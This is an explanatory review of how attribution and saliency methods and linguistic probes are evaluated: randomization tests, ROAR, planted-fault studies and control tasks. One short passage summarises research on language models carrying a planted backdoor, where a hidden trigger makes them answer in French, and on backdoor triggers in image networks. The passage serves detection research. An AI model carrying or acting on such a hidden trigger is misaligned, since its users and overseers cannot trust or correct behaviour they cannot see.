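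After Angelakis randomized all the weights, the cosine similarity between the old and new maps was still 0.963, which would normally mean that the map ignores the weights. But the maps were not meaningfully similar by two other measures. Their rank correlation was negative, and the overlap between their top tenths of patches was 0.109, when chance alone would give 0.10.

The cosine is high because the scores are all positive and fairly even. If two maps have the same average and their scores are unrelated, their cosine is

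1 / (1 + v²)

where v is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their average. With v = 0.2, the cosine is 0.96. Angelakis's figure is therefore about what one would expect from two unrelated maps whose scores typically vary by a fifth around the average.

Angelakis concluded that cosine similarity is unreliable for smooth, positive maps. The gap between similarity measures is usually smaller. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, for example, the maps' Pearson correlation was higher than their rank correlation. A simple safeguard is to report each measure's value for unrelated maps of the same kind, as Angelakis did for the overlap.

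### Repaired versions of the test

Besides Smooth MPRT, Hedström and colleagues proposed *Efficient MPRT*, which doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It measures how much more complex a method's map becomes when the whole network is random:

score = (ξ(random) − ξ(trained)) / ξ(trained)

The complexity ξ is the entropy of the map's scores. To compute it, the researcher sorts the scores into 100 bins and finds the fraction pᵢ of scores in each bin:

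ξ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is low when most scores fall into a few bins and high when they spread evenly. A random network's outputs contain little information, so Hedström and colleagues expect a faithful map of it to have higher entropy. The test randomizes all layers at once, so their order no longer matters and only two maps are needed per image.

They applied it to ten methods and a control that assigned random scores. No method was consistently best across four combinations of network and dataset. Guided Backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the order from 2018. In some settings, the random control still beat LRP-ε, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad by a small margin, which casts doubt on the test as a measure of faithfulness.

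Efficient MPRT has its own serious flaw. Its bins record how many pixels have each value but not where those pixels are, so if randomization moved a bright region from a dog to the wall behind it, the test score could still be exactly 0. The new ranking of Guided Backpropagation is also hard to interpret, because gradient maps are speckled even for a trained network and may therefore have less room to become more complex.

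Hedström and colleagues also checked how reliable each version was. A reliable test's results should stay the same after small disturbances to the images or weights and change after large ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, average reliability over the 16 settings they report is about 0.65 for Efficient MPRT, 0.62 for Smooth MPRT and 0.61 for the original. The gains are small, and a test can be consistent without measuring the right thing.

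Later researchers have mostly used these tests as one check among several. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, groups the original test and its variants into one family of measures. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which evaluates maps for aerial and satellite images, uses Efficient MPRT and a *random logit* test. The random logit test compares a method's maps for two classes in the same trained network, as Sixt and colleagues had done.

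### Who made the criticisms

Several of the critics had a stake in the result. Binder and four of his five co-authors had also co-written the 2015 paper that introduced LRP. (One of them, Sebastian Lapuschkin, published then as Sebastian Bach.) Lapuschkin also worked on the repaired tests with Hedström. Sundararajan and Taly, who disputed the treatment of signs, had invented Integrated Gradients. Yona and Greenfeld had not designed the method they defended.

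Been Kim, one of the researchers behind the 2018 tests, also had an interest in the outcome, because she had helped develop SmoothGrad, whose maps changed a great deal when the labels were shuffled. Neither side's interest affects the algebra of SSIM, which anyone can check. These interests give more reason for caution about choices that a researcher could reasonably have made differently, such as blurring regions instead of blacking them out, or leaving an edge detector out of the comparison.

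### Which failures survive

The objections apply most strongly to using the test to rank methods. Noise, the choice of similarity measure and the order in which layers are randomized can each change which method scores best, so a lower similarity score does not make one passing method better than another. Binder and colleagues accept that changing the weights should change the explanation, but they recommend using the test only to detect whether randomization has any effect on a method's maps.

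A failure can still be informative when the maps before and after randomization are extremely similar. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) acknowledges the criticisms by Binder and colleagues but still runs the test, randomizing the last three fully connected layers of VGG-16. For SplitLRP, one of the methods it examines, the rank correlation stayed at about 1.00 and the similarity of the histograms of gradients at about 0.99. Noise would have lowered both figures. The retained lower layers explain some resemblance between the maps, but not why they are almost identical.

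The 2018 failures of gradient times input and Integrated Gradients are less convincing, because they depend largely on multiplying by the input and on dropping the signs. Kokhlikyan and colleagues removed the input factor from several methods and found that all those using unmodified gradients then changed when the weights were randomized. The input factor cannot explain the failures of Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which do not have one.

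The finding that best withstands the objections is that some methods give nearly the same map for every class. A researcher can show this in a single trained network by changing only the class, so it doesn't matter which features would survive randomization. Noise would make the maps differ more, so it doesn't explain their similarity. The one-object problem doesn't explain why the z⁺ rule gave matching maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel", because that photograph contained both animals. Sixt and colleagues got the same result with randomly chosen classes, which answers the objection that two closely related classes might deserve similar maps. Nie and colleagues found a similar weakness in Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet.

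Binder and colleagues' evidence for LRP does not overturn this result, because their VGG-16 maps used a mixture of rules, with LRP-z in the fully connected layers, rather than the z⁺ rule throughout.

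## Do methods that pass do better when the right answer is known?

Methods that pass the randomization test do not reliably do better on tests where the right answer is better known. Some of these tests plant a fault in a network and check whether the maps reveal it. Others compare maps with regions that experts have marked, or delete the highlighted pixels and measure how much the network's performance drops. Guided Backpropagation sometimes does well on these tests, and Integrated Gradients often does badly.

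### Recent results for vision and language models

In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) ran both kinds of test on the same networks. They trained 11 image classifiers on pet photographs and two sets of chest X-rays, then compared maps from five methods with masks of the animal or the diseased area. Pretraining the networks on other images made the maps depend more on the learned weights but did not consistently make them match the masks better.

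The main score takes as many of a map's top-ranked pixels as the mask contains and measures the share that lie inside the mask. A random ranking would score about 0.30 on the pets and 0.014 on collapsed lungs, because the masks cover those shares of the image on average. Integrated Gradients scored 0.33 to 0.36 on the pets and 0.018 to 0.032 on the lungs, a little better than chance. Grad-CAM reached 0.46 on the pets with one network, but its scores on the lungs were around chance.

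The signs of the scores did not help either. For the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, the share of positive scores that fell inside the mask was almost the same as the share of negative scores. Yet the signs are the part of an Integrated Gradients map that best passes the randomization test. The mask only marks where a person sees the animal, though, and a network sorting pets into two classes may find evidence both for and against a class on the same animal.

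*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on eight networks, most of them vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and relate the patches to one another. The methods' rankings on convolutional networks did not reliably carry over to transformers. Grad-CAM and a variant of it usually scored highest when the right answer was a box around the object, but scoring against pixel-by-pixel masks showed that much of their lead came from boxes being too easy to hit.

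Tests that delete pixels without retraining the network are no more settled. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) tried nine colors or patterns for filling the deleted area, using 6,000 explanations for a vision transformer, and concludes that deletion rankings depend too much on the filling to be reliable. Angelakis found that randomization and deletion tests conflicted on a small medical transformer. Integrated Gradients changed the most when the weights were randomized. RISE, which scores regions by covering random parts of the image, barely changed as measured by cosine similarity but did well on deletion tests, so Angelakis treats those good results with caution.

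For language models, researchers often score internal components instead of pixels, and can then check the scores by switching components off. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) measures how much of a model's behavior the top-scoring components preserve. Integrated Gradients scored between 0.91 and 1.46 on ten tasks, compared with roughly 0.2 for randomly chosen components. Gradient times input did about as well on four grammar tasks, but on four arithmetic tasks it scored 0.14, no better than random. So Integrated Gradients can work well on a language model's components even though it does poorly on pixels.

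Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, used pairs of sentences that differed in a known way. They scored features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activity as a sum of a few directions. Using the scores, they could identify sentiment they had inserted (0.792, where guessing gives 0.5) but not sentiment they had deleted (0.520).

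A component can also score highly if it takes part in a behavior without controlling it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines language models with a planted backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes them answer in French. In the late layers, a feature can score highly because it helps produce French, even when changing it does not control the backdoor.

### Deleting pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed the best-known deletion test, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), which works as follows:

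1. Make a map for every training and test image with the method under test.
2. Replace the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of each image's pixels with the average color.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat the training five times, average the results, and compare them with deleting pixels at random.

If a map marks the informative pixels, deleting them should lower accuracy more than random deletion does.

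Retraining the network on altered pictures deals with the objection that they are unlike anything it has seen. When Hooker and colleagues deleted 90% of the pixels at random, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet fell from 76.68% to about 0.5%. A network retrained on such pictures still reached 63.53%, so most of the original network's drop came from the pictures being unfamiliar rather than from lost information.

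| Which 90% of pixels they deleted | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random pixels | 63.53% |
| Pixels chosen by an edge detector | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, using the gradient | 11.09% |
| VarGrad, using the gradient | 10.41% |

Integrated Gradients, which many researchers count as passing the randomization test, did worse than random choice. So did the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation, which fails the test. The two successful methods, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, are variants of SmoothGrad, which did no better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

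Hooker and colleagues write that the three basic methods did worse than random choice at every level of deletion. But in their full results, deleting the 10% of pixels ranked highest by Guided Backpropagation lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 1.6 points more than deleting 10% at random, on all three datasets.

The poor results also depend on how the test handles the signs of the scores. Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by signed score, so a pixel with a strongly negative score counted as one of the least important. When they squared the scores first, all three basic methods did slightly better than random. Integrated Gradients therefore looks best on the randomization test when the comparison keeps the signs, but it beats random deletion on ROAR only when the ranking ignores them.

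More fundamentally, ROAR tests a new network rather than the one the map describes. Suppose two pixels always have the same value and the original network uses only the first. A faithful map highlights the first pixel, but deleting it doesn't lower the new network's accuracy, because that network can learn to use the second. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy can keep ROAR from detecting a good ranking, which is partly why they test several levels of deletion.

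The test probably favors methods that delete whole regions, because neighboring pixels in photographs are highly redundant. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove entire objects. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) tested this more directly on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs. Smoothing the maps of the paper's own method raised its ROAR score to about Grad-CAM's level.

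The shape of the deleted area may also reveal the answer. On Birdsnap, a collection of bird photographs, when Guided Backpropagation chose which pixels to delete, accuracy rose from 55.47% with half the pixels deleted to 59.76% with 90% deleted. Losing more pixels should not make birds easier to recognize. The flat-colored gaps probably traced the birds, and the new network learned to recognize birds from those shapes.

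Even so, the low ranking of Integrated Gradients has held up in repeats. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels had been removed in the order ranked by Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation, while Grad-CAM did well. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) had found much the same, also on CIFAR-10. Researchers still use ROAR. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that deleting half the pixels as ranked by its new version of Integrated Gradients cut accuracy to about 30%, well below the accuracy with the other methods it tried. That is a real improvement as measured by ROAR, though a smoother map could account for some of it.

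### Planting a fault

A researcher who builds a flaw into a network knows part of the right answer in advance. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo and colleagues tested up to 15 methods on four faults. They made a network rely on backgrounds, mislabeled some of its training images, reset its weights, and gave it images unlike those it was trained on.

To create the first fault, they pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The trained network then classified empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy, so it had learned to use them. The researchers compared each map with two answer keys. One weighted the whole background equally and gave the animal zero weight. Against this key, the gradient had a similarity (SSIM) of 0.62, Integrated Gradients 0.70 and Guided Backpropagation 0.58.

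SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, the two methods that did best on ROAR, scored only 0.063 and 0.075 against the first key. They scored 0.89 and 0.98 against the second, which weighted the background by the method's own map of the background without an animal. The first key unfairly penalizes a method that highlights a few parts of the background strongly. The second is partly circular, because the method's own map is used to define the right answer. The results are decent evidence that most of the maps highlighted the background, but they don't establish which method did so best.

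None of the methods revealed mislabeled training images. The researchers gave 10% of the images the wrong label and compared each image's map with the map from a network trained on the right label. The similarity between the maps ranged from 0.73 to 0.99. Both networks may have used the same parts of the picture and attached different labels to them, in which case accurate maps would also be similar.

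In the last test, the researchers showed pictures of clothing to networks trained on pictures of other things. The maps often looked like those from a network trained on clothing, although for the gradient and Integrated Gradients, the two networks' pixel rankings were unrelated. Someone looking at these maps might not notice that the network hadn't been trained on clothing.

The 54 participants in the same study rejected the network with the background fault less firmly than the one with random weights. With gradient or SmoothGrad maps, their median willingness to recommend a network, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 2 for the faulty network and 4 for a sound one. With Integrated Gradients, it was 3 for both. Most participants said that the faulty network's maps highlighted something unexpected, but some recommended it anyway.

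### A fault the user does not know about

People in that study could see the background in every picture, but in practice an engineer may not know what to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) therefore separates faults the user knows about from those the user does not.

The researchers planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in images from one class, such as hand X-rays of children before puberty. They counted a network as faulty if adding the signal to other images switched its prediction to that class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it did so less than 10% of the time. The table gives the similarity between each method's maps of tagged images and an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The first number in each cell is for the faulty network, and the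 second is for the normal network, which ignored the tag.

| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

Guided Backpropagation was best at highlighting the tag when the network relied on it, but it also gave the most false alarms, because its maps of the normal network highlighted the tag too. For telling the two networks apart, the difference between a method's scores on them matters more than either score. By that measure, Guided Backpropagation did best on knees and dogs and about as well as Integrated Gradients on hands. For dog breeds, the plain gradient matched the tag better when the network ignored the tag than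 when the network relied on it.

The results are different when the user has no tagged image. On ordinary hand X-rays, Guided Backpropagation's maps for the faulty and normal networks had a similarity of 0.75, compared with 0.35 to 0.39 for the other methods. The other methods' maps differed more, but a user would not know from this that a hospital tag was the cause. All four methods performed poorly on the blur, even when the researchers knew about it.

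Adebayo and colleagues then showed maps or other explanations to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants who saw SmoothGrad maps gave a faulty network a median recommendation of 3 out of 5, whether or not they knew that signals might have been planted. The only group that rejected the faulty network knew about the signals and used TCAV, which measures how much a class score depends on a concept the user has chosen.

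Planted faults can also be too easy to find. Zheng and colleagues found that some backdoor triggers determine a network's decision on their own, while others work only in combination with the rest of the image. Tests of saliency methods have mostly used the first kind, so a method that does well on them could still miss the second.

### Finding disease on chest X-rays

Many medical studies have used saliency maps to point to disease. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight methods on 10,675 images from a collapsed-lung dataset and 14,863 from a pneumonia dataset. They used four criteria:

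- *Utility*: whether the map finds the area that experts marked.
- *Randomization*: whether the map changes when the weights are random.
- *Repeatability*: whether two trainings of the same architecture give similar maps.
- *Reproducibility*: whether two different architectures give similar maps.

Every method failed at least one criterion. The researchers measured utility by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a map highlights most of the diseased pixels and few others. They compared the maps with a network trained specifically to locate the disease, and with an average of all the expert markings, which is the same for every patient.

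| | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| XRAI, the best saliency method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average of the expert markings | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients, the worst | 0.024 | 0.160 |

Only XRAI, which scores whole regions using Integrated Gradients, beat the average marking on both datasets, but it failed the randomization test on both. On pneumonia, SmoothGrad's maps located the disease better when the network was random than when it was trained.

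The randomization results look like the reverse of those from 2018, but the criteria for passing were different. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM passed on both datasets, as did Grad-CAM. Integrated Gradients failed on both, and the plain gradient failed on collapsed lungs. Arun and colleagues judged the methods only after randomizing every layer, and by then Guided Backpropagation's maps do change, as the corrected 2018 results also showed.

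The passing threshold also differed between methods. A method passed if its maps of the same image before and after randomization were less similar than the maps it produced for two different images using the trained network. The test was therefore easier to pass for methods whose maps varied less between patients.

Arun and colleagues are right that a hospital that wants to locate disease should train a network to do that, but their utility results are weaker evidence about faithfulness. They point out that a chest tube suggests a collapsed lung but may lie mostly outside the marked area. If the classifier relied on the tube, a faithful map would highlight it and get a lower score as a result.

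### What a map with the right total can't tell you

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some methods can do no better than guessing at a common task, predicting how the output would respond to a small change in one feature. The theorem applies to methods that are *complete* and *linear*, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which divides a prediction among features by averaging over many combinations of them. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

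Two models with a single input illustrate the problem. As the input goes from a reference value of 0 to its actual value of 2, the first model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1. The second model's output starts at 0, rises to 2 when the input is 1, and then falls back to 1. Completeness requires the score to equal the total change in output, so the input gets a score of 1 in both models. But increasing the input slightly from 2 would raise the first model's output and lower the second's.

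The theorem makes two assumptions. The reference must be able to lie outside the small range the user is asking about, as a black image usually does. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behavior inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it, and ordinary ReLU networks are rich enough for this. For any rule that reads the answer off the scores, Bilodeau and colleagues then proved that

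specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Suppose the user wants to know whether the output responds to a feature at all. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a response that exists, and specificity is the chance of correctly reporting that there is none. Each is measured on the model where it is lowest. A coin flip gives 0.5 for both, and by the theorem, no rule can achieve a sum above 1.

This is a worst-case result, and training might rarely produce the models it relies on. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They used each method to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. The gradient and SmoothGrad sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than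 chance on images. The image test was hard because it concerned individual pixels, which seldom matter much by themselves.

The theorem means that a positive Integrated Gradients score doesn't guarantee that increasing the feature would raise the output. The method can still correctly measure what it was designed to measure, which is how much each feature contributed compared with the reference. Someone who wants to know the effect of increasing a feature can test this by changing it and running the model again. For ten pixels and a model whose output changes no faster than its input, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of the effects they sought, with no false alarms.

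### Where the verdicts agree and conflict

The ROAR column below compares each method with random deletion. It uses signed scores and 90% deletion on ImageNet unless another dataset is listed. The last column compares each method with the average expert marking.

| Method | Upper weights random | ROAR | Highlights a known hospital tag | Locates collapsed lung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Pass | Worse | Moderately | Worse |
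| Integrated Gradients | Split | Worse | Moderately | Worse |
| Guided Backpropagation | Fail | Worse | Best, with most false alarms | No clear difference |
| Grad-CAM | Pass | Did well on CIFAR-10 | Not tested | No clear difference |
| XRAI | Fail, with all weights random | Not tested | Not tested | Better |

Grad-CAM is the only method in the table that passes the randomization test and does fairly well on the other tests, though its results there depend on the dataset and network. The plain gradient passes the randomization test but does poorly on the others. These tests are also less independent than they look. Been Kim, who helped design the 2018 randomization tests, is an author of ROAR, both planted-fault studies and the impossibility theorem, and Julius Adebayo is an author of the X-ray study.

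Guided Backpropagation's good results don't show that it uses the upper layers. The lower layers can detect a hospital tag or a collapsed lung, and highlighting either one doesn't require knowing which class the network chose. None of these tests measures whether a method can explain why a network preferred one class to another when the image contains evidence for both, which is where Guided Backpropagation should do worst.

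## Probes that could have memorized the answer

A probe can score well even on an untrained network. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax Than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) trained networks on tasks such as predicting the next word or translating English into German, then trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from those networks. The probe tagged 97.0% of words correctly with the best of these networks and 93.8% with a similar network whose weights were random.

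Much of the probing research of 2017 to 2019 had this problem. Researchers probed for parts of speech, verb tense, grammatical relations and other properties, and usually took high accuracy as evidence that a network had encoded the property. Some also ranked layers or whole models by their probes' scores. But as Hewitt and Liang point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, a strong enough probe with enough labeled examples can learn any task from a representation that preserves the whole input.

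### How a random network helps a probe

Zhang and Bowman's networks were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a sentence one word at a time and update a list of numbers at each step. Random weights scramble the information about the words in that list but don't erase it. Zhang and Bowman suspected that their probe, which had a hidden layer of 1,000 units, was identifying a word and its neighbors and memorizing which tag went with each combination. Word identity alone, without a network, is enough to get 89.9% of tags right if each word is given the tag it most often had in the training data.

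A general rule usually takes fewer examples to learn than a long list of combinations, so they cut the probe's training data.

| Probe's training data | Best trained network | Untrained network, first layer | Most common tag for each word |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 97.0% | 93.8% | 89.9% |
| 10% | 96.1% | 90.6% | 88.6% |
| 1% | 94.8% | 74.5% | 81.8% |

With 1% of the data, the probe on the untrained network did worse than the simple word list, while the probe on the trained network lost only about two points.

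Zhang and Bowman then trained probes to name a word a few positions away, choosing from about 1,000 moderately common words. The untrained network did better than every trained one. This is good evidence that the trained networks had learned something about grammar, because memorizing neighboring words should have been easier with the untrained network. But the 97.0% score alone is weak evidence of this, because most of it could be reached without training the network.

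### Building a control task on one sentence

Hewitt and Liang kept the trained network and randomized the labels instead. For each distinct word, or *type*, they drew one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, with common tags more likely to come up, and gave that tag to every occurrence, or *token*, of the word. The sentence "The duck can duck" has four tokens but three types, so both occurrences of "duck" get the same tag.

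| Token | Real tag | Control tag |
|---|---|---|
| The | determiner | adverb |
| duck | noun | preposition |
| can | modal verb | plural noun |
| duck | verb | preposition |

The control tags are unrelated to grammar. To predict them, a probe has to identify each word and memorize its tag, so it can do no better than chance on words missing from its training data. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the control tags.

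Each word type must keep the same random tag throughout. If every occurrence of "duck" had its own random tag, no probe could beat chance on new sentences, and all probes would look highly selective. The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues omits this condition, describing a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs.

Hewitt and Liang built a second control, for dependency edges. In the real task, the probe has to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. In the example, "The" depends on the first "duck". For the control, they randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: the word always points to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

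Low selectivity shows that a probe could have reached a high score by memorizing, but not that it did so on the real task.

### What the probes scored on ELMo

They probed ELMo, a popular language model at the time, which has two LSTM layers on top of a layer of word vectors that ignore context. The simplest probes were linear for parts of speech and bilinear for dependency edges. A bilinear probe combines the vectors of two words using a single matrix of weights. The other probes had one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units.

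| Task and probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Dependency edges, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency edges, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

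For parts of speech, adding a hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and by 21.6 points on the control task. Choosing the stronger probe for its accuracy would therefore have added almost nothing except a greater capacity to memorize. For dependency edges, the probe with one hidden layer was slightly more accurate on the control task's arbitrary rules than on English grammar. The choice is harder here, though, because this probe also beat the bilinear one by 3.3 points on the real task. Hewitt and Liang concluded that a bilinear probe cannot extract some of ELMo's information about sentence structure.

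The paper's text gives the bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7 "with no regularization", but its table lists that number for a version trained with *dropout*, which randomly switches off some of a probe's inputs and hidden units during training. The default version's selectivity is 6.6. The bilinear probe is still more selective than the one-hidden-layer probe, but by about 7 points instead of 17.

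Dropout was the most common way to keep probes from becoming too powerful, but it didn't work reliably. It helped the linear and bilinear probes, but it lowered the selectivity of part-of-speech probes from 4.5 to 4.1 with one hidden layer and from 4.2 to 3.4 with two. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked much better, raising the one-hidden-layer probe's selectivity to 16.6 while lowering its accuracy by 0.1 points. Even this tiny probe got 80.6% of the control tags right. Penalizing large weights and using fewer training sentences also helped, but only at some settings, so a researcher would have to search for those settings.

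### The dispute over ELMo's layers

Several papers had reported that part-of-speech probes do better on ELMo's first layer than on its second, which suggested that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang compared the two layers with each other and with an untrained pair of LSTM layers that received ELMo's trained word vectors. These are the results for the linear probe:

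| Representation | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo's first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo's second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Tagging accuracy was hardly higher with the second layer than with the untrained network, and with the one-hidden-layer probe it was slightly lower (97.0 against 97.1). Selectivity nevertheless suggests that the second layer contains information about parts of speech that ELMo learned from context. The probe had more trouble identifying words from the second layer than from the untrained network, yet it tagged them at least about as well, so it was probably relying on something ELMo had learned in training.

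The case for preferring the second layer to the first is much weaker. The second layer's accuracy on the real task is lower, so its higher selectivity comes entirely from its lower control score. A layer can become more selective just because word identity is harder to recover from it, even if it represents parts of speech no better. Hewitt and Liang suggested that probes on the first layer may do better because word identity is easier to recover there, and they left open which layer is better. They write that the second layer was more selective with every probe on both tasks, but in their table the bilinear probe's selectivity for dependency edges was 6.7 on the first layer and 6.2 on the second.

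### Whether learning the task differs from finding the information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the idea that researchers should prefer weak probes. They define the purpose of probing as measuring how much information a representation R carries about a tag T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the representation. A probe's average loss can never be lower than H(T | R), so subtracting that loss from H(T) gives a minimum for the information the representation carries about the tag. The probe with the lowest loss gives the closest estimate. For English, H(T) was 3.61 bits, and their best probe on the language model BERT had a loss of 0.23 bits, so BERT's representation carries at least 3.38 bits about the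 tag. On this view it doesn't matter whether the probe "learned the task", and they call Hewitt and Liang's question a "false dichotomy".

Pimentel and colleagues themselves proved that, under this definition, BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the raw text, provided that every sentence gets its own distinct set of vectors. Processing a sentence can't add information to it, and keeping the vectors distinct means none is lost. The same would hold for an untrained network that keeps sentences distinct, so a perfect probe would measure a fact about English without revealing anything about BERT. They concluded that researchers should study how *easily* a probe can extract information, though they didn't offer a way to measure this. With that conclusion, they conceded most of what Hewitt and Liang needed, because limiting a probe's power is a crude way to test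 how easily it can extract information.

Instead of a control task, Pimentel and colleagues used a *control function*, which replaces each of BERT's vectors with a fixed vector for the word, such as one from the older system fastText. The *gain* is the extra information in BERT's vectors. For parts of speech, the estimated gain was positive in only five of eleven languages and slightly negative in the others. The true gain can't be negative, so the probes had missed information that was there, even though each estimate used the best of 50 probes. For dependency labels, which depend more on context, the estimated gain was positive in every language but never much above 12%.

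They also objected that control tasks don't resemble language. In the example above, "duck" is a noun once and a verb once, but its control tag never varies, so the ideal solver is a lookup table. They asked why a test should penalize memorization, given that people learn words by memorizing them. The point about ambiguity exposes a real gap, because the control task measures how well a probe memorizes single words, whereas Zhang and Bowman's explanation involved combinations of neighboring words. A probe might memorize those combinations without scoring any higher on the control. The general lack of resemblance seems less serious, since a control only has to be something the network can't have learned.

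### Two criteria that nearly coincide on paper

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended Hewitt and Liang's distinction with the same mathematics. They split a probe's loss into three parts:

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's predictions are from the true probabilities. They argue that the loss can be low either because the representation is informative or because the probe has learned the task well, so it is valid to distinguish the two.

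This is only partly convincing. KL is never negative, so a well-fitted probe can't push the loss below what the information allows. The loss of 0.23 bits on BERT requires at least 3.38 bits of information, whichever probe is used. The equation does show that when one representation gives a lower loss than another, the reason may be more information or a better fit.

Zhu and Rudzicz also derived the errors of selectivity and gain as estimates of the information. If a researcher measures both by loss instead of accuracy, each error is the KL term for the real task minus the KL term for the control, and the two differ only by amounts that don't depend on the probe. The derivation treats control tags as independent of the representation. That is wrong for Hewitt and Liang's control task, where the tag depends on the word and the representation reveals the word. (If it always reveals the word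 completely, the extra term is still a constant and the result survives.)

In practice the two criteria agreed much less. Zhu and Rudzicz ranked over 10,000 probe settings by each criterion, and the rank correlation was 0.16 for English, 0.14 for Spanish and 0.09 for French. The correlations between the accuracy and loss versions of a single criterion were also low, at 0.06 to 0.18, so all of these rankings are probably unstable. Zhu and Rudzicz instead describe the agreement between the two criteria as high, because it is similar to the agreement between versions of one criterion. Two researchers using different criteria could easily choose different probes.

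### Control accuracy depends on the network too

Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe could learn a control task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this in *Probing via Prompting* by giving the same control task to probes on a trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and on a copy with random weights. They also tried a method without a separate probe, training a series of vectors placed before the text so that GPT-2 itself would output the tag.

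| Method | Real task, trained GPT-2 | Control task, trained GPT-2 | Real task, random GPT-2 | Control task, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |

Control accuracy fell sharply for all three methods when the network's weights were random, so it does not depend only on the probe. The two kinds of control also give conflicting results for prompting. Prompting has the lowest selectivity on the trained model, at 19.8, but on the random model it barely beats always guessing the most common tag, as a method that learns little by itself should.

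Li and colleagues are right that control accuracy depends on both the probe's capacity and how easily word identity can be read from the representation. Hewitt and Liang themselves used the second factor to explain the results for ELMo's layers. Selectivity is therefore most useful for choosing between probes on a single representation, since a difference in selectivity between representations could come from either factor.

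The random GPT-2 did far worse than Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTMs. It isn't clear whether this was because GPT-2 has a different architecture or because Li and colleagues trained their probes for only one pass through the data, which leaves little time for memorizing.

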